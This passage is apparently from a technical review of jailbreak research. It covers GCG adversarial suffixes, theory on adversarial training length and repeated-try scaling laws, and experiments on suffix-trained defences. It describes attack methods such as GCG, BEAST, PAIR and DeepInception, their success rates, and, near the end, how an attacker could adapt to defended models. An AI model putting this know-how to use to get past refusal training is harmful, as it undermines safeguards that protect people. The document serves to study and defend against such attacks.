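*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for features inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits activations into many separate features, which are often easier to interpret. The study found that a few critical suffix tokens affect refusal features in a similar way to the model's features for harmful content. GCG failed on both models tested, so the study had to use ready-made suffixes, and the result may not apply to GCG strings.

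### The earlier geometric account

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* that a trigger acts as a summary of the text it is meant to produce. They studied the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and a trigger from Wallace and colleagues that makes it write racist text. They averaged the final-layer representations of the tokens in each sentence and compressed the results to fewer dimensions. The trigger's representation was close to those of racist sentences and further from those of sentences on other subjects.

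The results were less clear for triggers on two other topics, opposition to vaccines and belief in a flat Earth. These triggers were close to sentences on their topic whichever side the sentences took, and the model sometimes wrote in favour of vaccination. A trigger's position therefore seems to reflect its topic more than its effect.

One would also expect this from the words in the triggers, since several name the subject. Word order provides a better test. Subhash and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the four words in the first trigger on a similar model, and only six produced coherent racist text. If the other 18 orders are just as close to racist sentences as those six, closeness can't explain why the trigger works.

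An early hypothesis was that the triggers attract too much attention, but there was no conclusive evidence of this in a small sentiment classifier. That finding is compatible with the later results on GCG. GPT-2 and the classifier had no safety training, so their triggers had no refusal to suppress, and a chatbot suffix also has to work on requests about unrelated subjects.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

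The dominance and feature accounts may both be right, since one concerns the strength of the suffix's contribution and the other its content. Researchers could vary the two separately to find out which matters more. For example, they could take the poem suffix, which does not jailbreak Llama-2, and scale up its contribution to the template tokens until it is as dominant as a GCG suffix. If strength alone matters, the model should start to comply, so continued refusal would mean that content matters too. The reverse test would keep the strength of a GCG suffix's contribution but replace its direction with that of the poem suffix.

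Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured the suffix's contribution along a single fixed direction, the average difference between successful and failed attacks, and found a similar relationship with universality. Universal suffixes therefore seem to push the model both hard and in a common direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the meaning of that direction, and its relation to the refusal direction, to future work.

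Putting the string before the request poses a different challenge to the dominance account. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five models of about 7 billion parameters, with the optimised string either before or after the request. Neither position was better overall. On Qwen2.5-7B, strings succeeded 60% of the time before the request and 45% after it, while on Mistral-7B the figures were 71% and 94%.

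In successful attacks where the attack string came after the request, the later layers attended more to the string. When the string came first, most layers attended more to the request, but the attacks still worked. GCG can therefore succeed without high attention to the attack string.

The order of the text may explain this. A string in front of the request can change how the model represents the request, so later tokens can pick up the string's influence by drawing on the request. Eddoubi and colleagues also measured attention from the answer tokens rather than the template tokens, and attention weights alone do not show how much each position contributes. One test of the explanation would be to block the request tokens from attending to the string while still letting the template tokens attend to it. If the attack then fails, the string must work by altering the request's representation.

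### Evidence from larger and newer models

The evidence linking dominance to universality comes from two models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer, and the evidence for the damping defence comes from models of up to 8 billion. Other parts of the explanation have support from larger models. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues tested their detector on models of up to 27 billion, with a preliminary analysis of a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither result shows that suffixes dominate the template tokens of a large model.

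Fine-tuning experiments suggest that answer format also matters in larger models. Zhao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 harmless answers in a given format, without using a suffix. Training on numbered points raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 0% to 72.7%, compared with 4.9% for poems and 0.5% for ordinary answers. Llama-2 showed much the same contrast between poems and numbered points, although fine-tuning a model is a different kind of attack from adding a string.

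The first few words of an answer still matter in newer models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It warns that services that let users write the start of the model's answer still create a safety risk.

In reasoning models, the special tokens that mark the start and end of reasoning may play a similar role. When the user switches reasoning off, these tokens remain in the text with nothing between them. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found attention heads that attend to this empty span when the model processes a harmful request. Removing these heads weakened refusal more than removing random heads did.

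Outside researchers can't repeat the blocking and copying experiments on commercial models because they don't have access to the internal activations. The companies have that access, but they might find few successful attacks to study, since plain GCG strings from small open models rarely work on their newer systems.

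## Theory: what has been proved about attack length and repeated tries

An attacker whose string fails can make it longer or try again. Researchers have proved results about both, but only for models much simpler than a real chatbot. Fu and colleagues proved a bound which suggests that the attacks used in training can be much shorter than the attacks the model later has to resist. If the later attack has M tokens, a training length proportional to √M is enough to stop the bound from growing. They also support this with training experiments on five language models. Two other groups have derived formulas for how quickly a model's chance of resisting every attempt falls as the attempts add up, but another researcher disputes both.

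### A regression problem in place of a chatbot

The theorem is about a model that predicts a number. Each task has a hidden list of d weights, w, drawn at random. The model sees N examples, each with an input xᵢ (a list of d random numbers) and its correct label yᵢ = w · xᵢ. It must then predict w · x_q for a new input, the query x_q. The model has to infer w from the examples in its prompt, because w changes from task to task.

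The model is a transformer with one layer and a simplified, linear form of attention. If the numbers in each input are independent with variance 1, training leads to a model that predicts

a × (y₁(x₁ · x_q) + y₂(x₂ · x_q) + …) / (number of examples)

Each example contributes its label to the prediction, weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Training only has to set the number a, which controls how strongly the model responds to its examples. With many examples and a = 1, the prediction is close to the right answer.

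The attacker adds M more examples with correct labels, then shifts each of their inputs by a distance of at most ε. The limit matters, since an earlier analysis without one had found that changing a single example was always enough. The attacker's best move is to shift each added input straight towards the query or straight away from it, depending on the sign of its label, so that all the errors point the same way. This pushes the prediction off by

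a × ε × (length of x_q) × (|y₁| + … + |y_M|) / (N + M)

where the labels are those of the added examples. The push grows with M, and it works by giving the added examples far more weight than they deserve. With d = 20 and ε² = 20, a shift changes an example's similarity to the query by about 20, when the usual size is about 4.5. GCG suffixes also make unusually strong contributions to attention, so the simplified attack does have something in common with the real one.

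### The loss and the trained solution

Adversarial training here means choosing the model that does best against an attack with M_train perturbed examples. The measure is half the squared error. Its exact value is awkward to minimise, so Fu and colleagues minimised a larger quantity with a simple formula, called a surrogate loss. They split the error into four pieces and used the inequality

½(p + q + r + s)² ≤ 2(p² + q² + r² + s²)

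Two of the pieces stay at zero throughout training, given the starting point they assume. The other two are the ordinary prediction error and the attacker's push. For independent inputs with variance 1, the surrogate loss comes to

2d × (G(M_train) × a² − 2a + 1)

where

G(M) = 1 + (d + 1)/(N + M) + ε²dM²/(N + M)²

The first two terms of G would be there without an attacker. The third comes from the attack, and it contains M² because the push grows with M and the loss squares the push.

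This is a quadratic in a, with its lowest point at a = 1/G(M_train). Fu and colleagues prove that gradual training from a small enough starting point reaches this solution. Longer attacks in training make G larger, so the model responds less to its examples.

### Where the square root comes from

To see how the trained model copes with a different attack length, put a = 1/G(M_train) into the same formula with M_test in place of M_train. Dropping a term that only lowers the total gives Theorem 2 for this case:

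error under attack ≤ 2d × (G(M_test) / G(M_train)² + 1)

For inputs with any covariance matrix Λ, which records how the numbers in an input vary together, the theorem has the same shape with matrices in place of numbers:

error under attack ≤ 2 Tr[Λ³ G(M_test) G(M_train)⁻² + Λ]

G(M) is now the matrix (N + M + 1)/(N + M) × Λ² + Tr(Λ)/(N + M) × Λ + ε²M²Tr(Λ)/(N + M)² × I, where Tr(Λ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Λ and I is the identity matrix.

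The square root follows from the powers of M. The damage from the later attack grows as M_test². Training makes a shrink as 1/M_train², and the loss squares a, so training reduces the damage by a factor that grows as M_train⁴. The result depends on

M_test² / M_train⁴ = (√M_test / M_train)⁴

which stays the same if M_train grows in proportion to √M_test. An attack four times as long calls for training attacks only twice as long.

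Corollary 1 states this more generally. It assumes that neither attack is much longer than the N original examples and that ε is proportional to √d, so a perturbation can be about as large as an input. The error under attack is then at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

where O(d) means "at most some constant times d". Only the last term depends on the attack lengths.

### A worked example

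Take d = 20, N = 100 and ε² = 20, and let the later attack perturb 100 examples. Then

G(100) = 1 + 21/200 + 400 × 100²/200² = 101.1

If training used ten perturbed examples,

G(10) = 1 + 21/110 + 400 × 10²/110² = 4.50

and the bound is 40 × (101.1/4.50² + 1) = 240. The table gives the bound for other training lengths. It also gives the actual error under the attacker's best move, which in such a simple model one can estimate directly, and the error when nobody attacks.

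| Perturbed examples in training | Response a | Bound on error under attack | Actual error under attack (approximate) | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 2,802 | 470 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 240 | 60 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 67 | 22 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 40 | 11 | 9.8 |
| (Model that always answers zero) | 0 | | 10 | 10 |

Training with just ten perturbed examples cuts the bound by more than 90%, and training with 20 brings it most of the way to its lowest possible value. The actual error falls in a similar pattern, so the bound describes the trend fairly well even though it is three to six times too high.

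The size of the bound means much less. However long the training attacks are, the bound can't fall below 2d, which is 40 here. A model that ignores its prompt and always answers zero has an error of only d/2, or 10, so the theorem can't be used to show that any trained model is better than one that has learned nothing. The bound is loose partly because the proof splits the error into four pieces, two of which are zero. Splitting it into two would halve every figure in the bound column, but the minimum would still be 20.

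The last column shows that the model becomes robust by responding less and less to its examples. After training on 100 perturbed examples, its prediction is about 0.01 times the normal one. Attacks then have almost no effect, but the model is almost useless, with an error of 9.8 on clean prompts. Theorem 2 doesn't capture this loss of accuracy because it covers only the error under attack.

A better training method wouldn't avoid the drawback in this example. If the attacker can perturb even ten examples, the best choice of a against the exact attack is zero, because the perturbations are so large that the examples do more harm than good.

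### When the square root is enough

The square-root rule keeps the bound from growing as the attack gets longer, for a fixed number of original examples. In the worked example, an attack on 25 examples after training on five gives a bound of 195. Making the attack four times as long gives a bound of 240 if the training attacks are twice as long, and 951 if the training length stays at five.

But the last term of Corollary 1 also contains N². If M_train equals √M_test, that term stays at the order of N² however long the attack is, and it can be far larger than the other terms. The rule can then hold while the training achieves very little. Suppose the prompt has 10,000 original examples, the attacker adds another 10,000, and training used 100 adversarial examples, the square root of the attacker's number. The bound is about 3,770, compared with 4,060 without adversarial training.

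This follows from the formula for G, whose attack term depends on M/(N + M), the share of the prompt that the attacker controls. An attacker who controls half the prompt does about the same damage at any prompt length, but 100 perturbed examples are half of a short prompt and only 1% of a very long one. If the prompt and the attack grow together, the training length has to grow in proportion to keep the same protection. The square-root rule fits the usual setting for suffix attacks, where a request of roughly fixed length is followed by a suffix of varying length.

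### How well regression stands in for refusal

Fu and colleagues give several reasons for treating the regression problem as a model of jailbreaking. If each token is written as a vector of zeros with a single 1, a prompt is a series of vectors, like the inputs in the regression problem. Swapping one token for another moves its vector by a distance of √2, so searching for a suffix resembles searching for perturbations within a fixed radius. The sizes are also comparable, since a token's vector has length 1 and a swap moves it by about 1.4 times that, while the corollary lets the attacker move an input by an amount proportional to its typical length. Finally, adversarial training in both settings generates attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them.

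They also acknowledge that a jailbreak attacker wants a specific harmful answer, while the regression attacker succeeds with any large error.

A bigger difference is that the regression model learns about its task only from the examples in its prompt, so an attacker who corrupts them leaves it with nothing reliable. A chatbot can recognise a harmful request from the request itself and give much the same refusal whatever the suffix contains, so it loses little by ignoring the suffix. It may therefore be able to become robust without becoming useless, in which case the regression result is too pessimistic in this respect.

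The loss differs too. Fu and colleagues train language models by combining a loss on attacked requests with a second loss that rewards good answers to ordinary ones. The regression problem has no second loss, so nothing stops the response from shrinking towards zero. The closest equivalent would be a chatbot trained only to refuse, which might refuse everything.

The simplified attention also leaves out order. The prediction is a sum over examples, so the perturbed ones have the same effect wherever they appear, and the result is not specific to suffixes. In a real language model, position matters because a suffix can affect only what comes after it. The square root also depends on each extra example adding about as much damage as the one before. Nothing guarantees this for tokens, and longer suffixes did not always do better in the experiments that varied their length.

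The theorem gives reason to expect that training length matters more than attack length, but experiments must determine whether the exponent is one half for language models.

### Two laws for repeated tries

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, study an attacker who keeps the prompt fixed and draws many answers. They find that as the number of answers grows, the chance that all of them are safe falls slowly without an attack string and can fall much faster with one.

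Let P be the chance that a single answer to a given request is safe. P differs from request to request. If the answers are independent, the chance that all k of them are safe is Pᵏ, and the average over requests is

chance of holding out = average of Pᵏ

Requests with a low P contribute almost nothing to this average after a few tries. After many tries, the average comes almost entirely from the safest requests, so the shape of the curve depends on how many requests have a P close to the maximum.

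Halder and colleagues describe that end of the distribution with three numbers, μ, ν and c. The highest value P can approach is e^(−μ), where μ is zero or more. If P = e^(−μ) × (1 − u), then u is the fraction by which a request's P falls short of that maximum. For small t, they assume the share of requests with u below t is about c × t^ν. A small ν means that many requests are close to the maximum.

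The result follows in two steps. The factor e^(−μ) is common to all requests, so raising it to the power k gives e^(−μk). What is left is the average of (1 − u)ᵏ. This is close to e^(−ku), which is tiny unless u is at most about 1/k, and the share of such requests is about c × k^(−ν). Doing the average properly adds only a constant factor C:

chance of holding out ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power of k remains. The exponential eventually dominates when μ is positive, which happens if even the safest request has a real chance of getting an unsafe answer.

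In these terms, the power law of Feng and colleagues is the case μ = 0. They assume that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which always allows success rates arbitrarily close to zero.

### What the two laws look like in numbers

Suppose that the share of requests whose chance of an unsafe answer is below t equals √t. Then ν = ½ and the average chance of an unsafe answer is one third, but 10% of requests have a chance below 1%. This is one of the Beta distributions, and the exact formula of Feng and colleagues simplifies to

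chance of holding out = (1/1.5) × (2/2.5) × … × (k/(k + 0.5)) ≈ 0.89/√k

If an attack string keeps this spread but multiplies every request's chance of a safe answer by 0.98, even the safest request gets an unsafe answer 2% of the time, so μ = −ln 0.98 ≈ 0.02. For comparison, the second column of the table assumes every request has the same one-third chance of an unsafe answer.

| Tries | All requests equally hard | Unequal requests, no attack | Unequal requests, at least 2% unsafe |
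|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27.0% | 22.1% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 2.8% | practically 0 |

The last two columns are almost the same after one try and differ only modestly after ten. After 1,000 tries, every attempt has failed for 2.8% of requests in the first of these columns and for practically none in the second. An evaluation with a few tries per request could easily miss an attack that makes a large difference to someone who tries many times.

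The choice of law also matters to anyone who predicts risk from a small test. Feng and colleagues extrapolate from n tries to N with

failure after N tries = failure after n tries × (n/N)^ν

where failure means that the attack has not yet succeeded. In the example without an attack, this turns 8.8% after 100 tries into 2.8% after 1,000, which is right. On real data, their predictions for 1,000 tries, made from 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Another passage in the paper gives 1.25.) But applied to the last column, the formula would predict that about 0.4% of requests still hold out after 1,000 tries, when the true figure is far below one in a billion. If μ is positive, a power law makes the model look safer than it is.

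### Whether a longer attack is a stronger one

Halder and colleagues built a second model, based on the physics of disordered magnets, to explain why an attack string might raise μ. In this model, an answer is a string of symbols that can each take one of two values, and each prompt defines a random landscape that makes some strings more probable than others. The probable strings form clusters, some of which the researchers label unsafe. An attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls answers towards the centres of the unsafe clusters.

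When the field is weak, μ is zero because some prompts still give the unsafe clusters almost no probability. A strong field makes μ positive, since every prompt then gives those clusters some probability. A single mechanism can therefore produce the assumptions behind both laws, but this doesn't show that language models work this way.

The abstract of the third version of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) links short injected prompts to a weak field and a power law, and long ones to a strong field and an exponential. If this were right, it would be the only theoretical result to connect the length of an attack with the value of repeated tries.

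In the June 2026 account of the same work, Halder and colleagues refer to the attack's strength instead of its length, and the evidence favours this version. They report that a power law still fits the results under attack for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, while the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly depart from it. They conclude that the form of the law depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. Length alone can't explain the difference, because the same kind of attack can be strong against one model and weak against another.

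Other experiments also show that longer attacks are not always stronger. Li and colleagues' unoptimised 200-token paragraphs rarely broke Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas Zou and colleagues' 20-token universal suffix broke it on most requests. Greater length may help an optimised attack, but nobody has derived this from the magnet model, which has no variable for the number of tokens. The link to length is therefore an interpretation of the model.

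### The finite-size objection

In *Escaping Alignment*, from September 2026, Marco Biroli offers a more mundane explanation of the exponential. A test set has a limited number of requests, and one of them has to be the hardest. If q₁ to qₙ are the chances of success on n requests, the measured failure rate after k tries is

((1 − q₁)ᵏ + (1 − q₂)ᵏ + … + (1 − qₙ)ᵏ) / n

Each term falls exponentially. While many terms still matter, their sum can look like a power law. Once the terms for all the other requests are negligible, the hardest request determines the curve, which becomes exponential. This happens after roughly 1/q tries, where q is the chance that a single try succeeds on the hardest request. A larger test set would probably include a harder request and delay the change.

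How soon the effect appears depends on ν, where t^ν is the share of requests whose chance of success per try is below t. The hardest of n requests then typically has a chance of about n^(−1/ν). For 400 requests and ν = ½, that is one in 160,000, so few experiments would make enough tries to reach the exponential. With ν = 2 it is one in 20, and the curve would bend after a few dozen tries. The objection is therefore serious mainly when very hard requests are rare.

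Biroli tested it on 400 AdvBench requests to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 10,000 tries per request. Each try added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt. Under one judge's verdicts, the curve became exponential between 100 and 1,000 tries. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests, each subset followed the common curve until its hardest request began to determine the curve's shape, which took more tries in larger subsets. A true exponential would start at about the same number of tries whatever the size of the test set.

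This is good evidence that the exponential in Biroli's own data comes from the test set, but weaker evidence about the results of Halder and colleagues, who used GCG and AutoDAN. Biroli's theory covers attacks that draw each alteration independently from the same distribution, and explicitly excludes searches such as GCG. An optimised string might well give every request a real chance of failure, as the strong-attack account requires. *Escaping Alignment* says only that the reported exponential is "consistent with" a finite-size effect.

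No finite test can fully determine μ, because it depends on the safest requests that exist, including those outside the test set. If an attack succeeds on all of 300 randomly chosen requests, up to about 1% of all requests could still be immune (with 95% confidence). If 1% were immune, the failure rate would never fall below 1%, however many tries the attacker made.

### Judge errors as another source of the exponential

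Judge errors, which inflate success rates over many tries, can produce the same curve. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers to every request, the measured chance of a safe answer can't exceed 0.99, so the measured μ will be positive even if the model's true μ is zero.

Biroli's results suggest that this happens in practice. The early exponential appeared when a small safety model called Granite Guardian judged the answers. It flagged 4.4% of them, but in a blind check people agreed with only 14% of its flags, so nearly 4% of all its verdicts were false flags. The HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same answers, and people agreed with 79% of those flags. The curve Biroli fitted to the HarmBench verdicts changes to an exponential at about 20,000 tries, beyond the end of the experiment.

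In their main comparison, Halder and colleagues used Mistral-7B to judge answers both with and without an attack string, so a constant error rate would have affected both. But if attack strings produce more strange, half-relevant answers, as Chouldechova and colleagues suspect, the error rate could be higher with an attack string and contribute to the exponential seen with one. People could check by reading the flagged answers to the requests that took the most tries, since those requests determine μ.

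### A drifting exponent

Biroli also disputes the power law, which requires a constant exponent. In the same experiment, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries, with no sign of settling.

Biroli's alternative treats each try as an attempt to cross a barrier. The chance that one altered prompt gets an unsafe answer is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

where α is a fixed barrier for the request, η is a further barrier that changes at random with each alteration, and T is the temperature setting. Biroli assumes that α follows a bell curve across requests. Success rates then have fewer extremely low values than a Beta distribution allows, so the failure rate falls faster and faster, though still more slowly than an exponential.

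Biroli fitted the model's five adjustable numbers to tests with up to 100 alterations per request. The model's predictions of the failure rate for up to 10,000 alterations were typically off by a factor of 1.2 on two Qwen language models. Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.7 on one and almost 2 on the other. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 tries, so the choice between them matters only for long extrapolations. The tests covered open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and, for the main results, one set of requests.

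The formula also distinguishes between drawing several answers to one altered prompt and altering the prompt again. In Biroli's model, the two help about equally at first, but further answers to the same prompt bring diminishing returns once their number reaches roughly e^α, using the average α. That number is about 6 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 8 for the 7B version. After that, a bad alteration is likely to keep failing, so a new one helps more. If something similar holds for suffixes, 200 different strings should break more requests than 200 answers to one string of the same average strength. Biroli's theory doesn't extend to optimised suffixes, but Liao and Sun found a similar advantage for variety when they compared ways of drawing suffixes from their generator.

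## Experiments that train models on short suffixes to resist long ones

The theorem predicts that training on short attacks protects against much longer ones, but it concerns a small regression model. To test this on chatbots, Fu and colleagues trained five open models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Models trained on 20-token suffixes resisted long suffixes well. However, the experiments don't establish that the necessary training length grows as the square root of the attack length. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request in plain language still succeeded about half the time.

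### The training loss and its cost

In adversarial training, a search finds strings that break the current version of the model, an update makes the model more likely to refuse them, and the search starts again on the updated model. Simple versions had given poor results on language models before the 2024 benchmark paper *HarmBench* reported a success. GCG broke the paper's adversarially trained version of Mistral 7B on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The training helped less against some other attacks, and the paper suggests training on several kinds of attack at once.

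Fu and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

α × (attack loss) + (1 − α) × (ordinary loss)

The attack loss is the average of −log p(safe answer | x + s), where x is a harmful request and s is a suffix GCG found for it. The ordinary loss, which keeps the model from refusing everything, is the average of −log p(good answer | ordinary request). Training used α = 0.2, with 8 attacked requests and 56 ordinary ones in each update.

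Finding the suffixes takes most of the computation. A training run had 125 updates with 8 suffixes each, or 1,000 in total. GCG tested 64 candidates in each of 150 rounds to find one suffix, so the whole run scored about 9.6 million candidates. Longer suffixes make each input longer, which takes more time and memory. On Vicuna-7B, training took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50.

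Each extra token therefore added about 14 minutes to a fixed training time of roughly nine hours, and training on 20 tokens instead of 50 cut the total by a third. The difference would be larger if the search had covered long suffixes as thoroughly as short ones. It tried the same number of candidates at every length, although a 50-token suffix has ten times as many positions to change as a 5-token one.

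*HarmBench* had reduced the computation in another way. It kept a pool of 180 attack strings and, at each training update, improved eight of them with five rounds of GCG each. This took 40 rounds per update, compared with 1,200 for Fu and colleagues.

### The models and the attacks

The five models were Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Fu and colleagues trained a separate version of each model for each of six suffix lengths (5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens), then attacked every version with suffixes of eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens. This gives 48 combinations of training and test length for each base model and attack method. Half of the 100 test requests came from HarmBench and half from AdvBench.

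They used five suffix attacks:

- GCG, with 500 rounds of 64 candidates.
- BEAST, which builds a suffix with a beam search.
- GCQ, which uses a second model to help choose the candidates it tests on the target.
- An AmpleGCG generator.
- A method called AutoDAN that writes a suffix token by token. It shares only its name with the AutoDAN that evolves handwritten prompts.

The two attacks without a suffix were PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, and DeepInception, a handwritten role-play prompt.

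The model gave ten answers to each attack, and the attack counted as successful if the HarmBench classifier judged any of them harmful, which is a demanding test for the defence.

### Attack success by suffix length

The clearest results come from an additional experiment on a larger model, Vicuna-13B, which Fu and colleagues attacked with GCG.

| Suffix length in the attack | ASR without adversarial training | ASR after training on 5 tokens | ASR after training on 20 tokens |
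|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 11% | 12% |
| 10 | 94% | 19% | 9% |
| 20 | 99% | 30% | 11% |
| 40 | 96% | 53% | 6% |
| 60 | 98% | 55% | 6% |
| 80 | 96% | 67% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% | 8% |
| 120 | 98% | 68% | 7% |

Before the training, even 5-token suffixes nearly always worked, so the first column can't show whether longer suffixes are stronger. In the second column, longer suffixes succeed more often against a model that has learned to resist 5-token ones, up to about 70% of the time. After training on 20-token suffixes, extra length doesn't help, even at six times the training length.

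The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models behaved similarly. After they were trained on 20-token suffixes, GCG succeeded on 6% to 11% of requests to Mistral-7B and 1% to 8% of requests to Llama-3-8B, with no upward trend for either model. BEAST, which was not used in training, succeeded on 8% to 13% of requests to Mistral and 4% to 21% of requests to Llama-3.

Averaged over the eight suffix lengths, GCG succeeded on 23% of requests to Mistral with circuit breakers, compared with 8.5% when the model was trained on 20-token suffixes. On Llama-3, the average was 4.4% with either defence.

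Training on longer suffixes did not always make models more resistant. On Mistral, BEAST succeeded 10% of the time on average after training on 20-token suffixes and 18% after training on 30-token suffixes. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs.

The results also don't depend on training with GCG. When Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 30-token BEAST suffixes instead, ASR fell from nearly 100% to around 20% in every case.

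### What "at least 30%" means

Fu and colleagues report that training on 20-token suffixes reduced ASR "by at least 30%" in all experiments, but they do not say whether this means 30 percentage points or 30% of the original rate. The difference hardly matters for Vicuna-13B, where ASR fell by 80 to 92 percentage points.

It matters for attacks that were weak to begin with. A follow-up paper, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), reports success rates for 20-token attacks on models without adversarial training, using the same 100 requests but five answers per attack instead of ten. GCG succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna-7B, 94% to Mistral-7B, 86% to Qwen2.5-7B and 61% to Llama-2-7B-Chat. But GCQ succeeded on only 9% of requests to Llama-2. Doubling the number of answers could at most about double that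 rate, to 18%, which is too low for a fall of 30 points.

So the claim can hold in every setting only if it means a relative reduction. This is a low bar, since a fall from 10% to 7% would meet it, and the headline figure greatly understates how well the training protected against strong attacks such as GCG.

### Does the square root hold?

To test the theory, Fu and colleagues calculated the correlation between ASR and √M_test / M_train, where M_test is the suffix length in the attack and M_train is the length in training. If the square-root rule is right, ASR should rise with this ratio. For GCG, the correlation was above 0.7 on all five models. For the other attacks, it varied widely.

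| Attack | Correlation on Qwen2.5-7B | Correlation on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| BEAST | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| GCQ | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| AmpleGCG | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| AutoDAN (suffix version) | 0.16 | −0.12 |

On Llama-3-8B, only the GCG correlation was statistically significant. Fu and colleagues attribute the weak correlations for AmpleGCG and AutoDAN to the strength of the defence, which pushed most success rates so close to zero that they barely varied. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the results for these two attacks provide no evidence for the rule. For BEAST and GCQ, Fu and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of attack may not carry over fully to others.

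Even the strong GCG correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With suffixes of up to 120 tokens, the ratio runs from about 0.04 to 2.2. Every value above 1.1 comes from models trained on five-token suffixes, so the upper half of the range reflects only one trained model per base model. The significance tests also appear to treat the 48 points as independent, although they come from only six trained models.

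A larger problem is that any quantity that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length should correlate reasonably well with ASR. Fu and colleagues report no comparison with other exponents. As a rough comparison, the table below gives the correlation of three such quantities with the 16 success rates for Vicuna-13B after training.

| Quantity | Correlation with ASR | Training length needed as the attack grows |
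|---|---|---|
| M_test / M_train | 0.90 | In proportion to M_test |
| √M_test / M_train | 0.97 | In proportion to the square root of M_test |
| √M_test / M_train² | 0.98 | In proportion to the fourth root of M_test |

The fourth-root rule fits at least as well as the square-root rule. Neither sixteen points from two trained models nor a high correlation with one ratio is enough to distinguish them.

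The same data do count against simple proportionality. If training length had to grow in proportion to attack length, a model trained on 20-token suffixes should be about as vulnerable to 80-token attacks as a model trained on 5-token suffixes is to 20-token attacks, but the measured attack success rates were 6% and 30%. The square-root rule instead predicts that the 6% should match the rate for training on 5 tokens and facing 5, which was 11%. That is closer, and the remaining gap would fit a rule in which the required training length grows even more slowly than the square root of the attack length. Alternatively, no power law may apply, and training on about 20 tokens may be enough to resist any suffix GCG can find within this budget.

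A direct test would find, for each attack length, the shortest training length that keeps ASR below a fixed level, such as 10%. Plotting training length against attack length on logarithmic axes would then give the exponent as the slope of the line through the points. The test would require training lengths between 5 and 20 tokens, attacks of several hundred tokens, and repeated training runs of ten or more hours each.

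### Attacks that rewrite the request

Fu and colleagues tested PAIR and DeepInception on two models. Neither attack adds a suffix, so the tests show whether the models learned something more general than resistance to strings at the end of a prompt.

| Training length | PAIR, Vicuna-7B | PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84% | 71% | 76% | 89% |
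| 5 | 53% | 20% | 39% | 0% |
| 10 | 48% | 17% | 15% | 0% |
| 20 | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 50% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 44% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 55% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

Training on five-token suffixes protected models against PAIR about as well as training on longer ones. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR's success rate stayed between 42% and 55% as the training suffixes got longer, a range that chance could easily produce with 100 requests. DeepInception stopped working entirely. It uses a fixed prompt, so a model only has to learn to refuse one kind of story, whereas PAIR revises its prompt up to ten times in response to the target's answers.

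The choice of which parts of the model to train may explain the whole pattern. Fu and colleagues adjusted only the matrices that set the attention weights. Ben-Tov and colleagues had found that GCG suffixes work by drawing an unusually large share of attention from the template tokens just before the answer. The training may therefore teach the model to give less weight to whatever follows the request. That would work against suffixes of almost any length but do little against PAIR, where the harmful request and the disguise are the same text. Measuring the suffix's dominance before and after training would test this idea, but nobody seems to have done so.

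### What an attacker could do against the trained models

In the tests by Fu and colleagues, GCG searched for suffixes on the adversarially trained models, so the attack could adapt to the defence. AmpleGCG could not adapt, because its generator had learned from suffixes that broke models without this training. Its near-zero success rate mostly shows that old suffixes stop working. An attacker could build a new generator from suffixes that break the defended model, if a search found enough of them.

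The GCG search was also fairly small, scoring 32,000 candidates per request, an eighth of the number in the original GCG experiments. Fu and colleagues used the standard objective and did not try reusing suffixes from an unprotected model or penalising refusal activity, the two techniques that had worked for Huang and colleagues against circuit breakers. The rate of 6% to 11% under ordinary GCG should therefore count as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

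An attacker can also switch methods. PAIR succeeds on 42% of requests against the best-defended version of Vicuna-7B and 17% against that of Qwen2.5-7B, so someone who tried PAIR and several suffix searches on each request would succeed at least that often.

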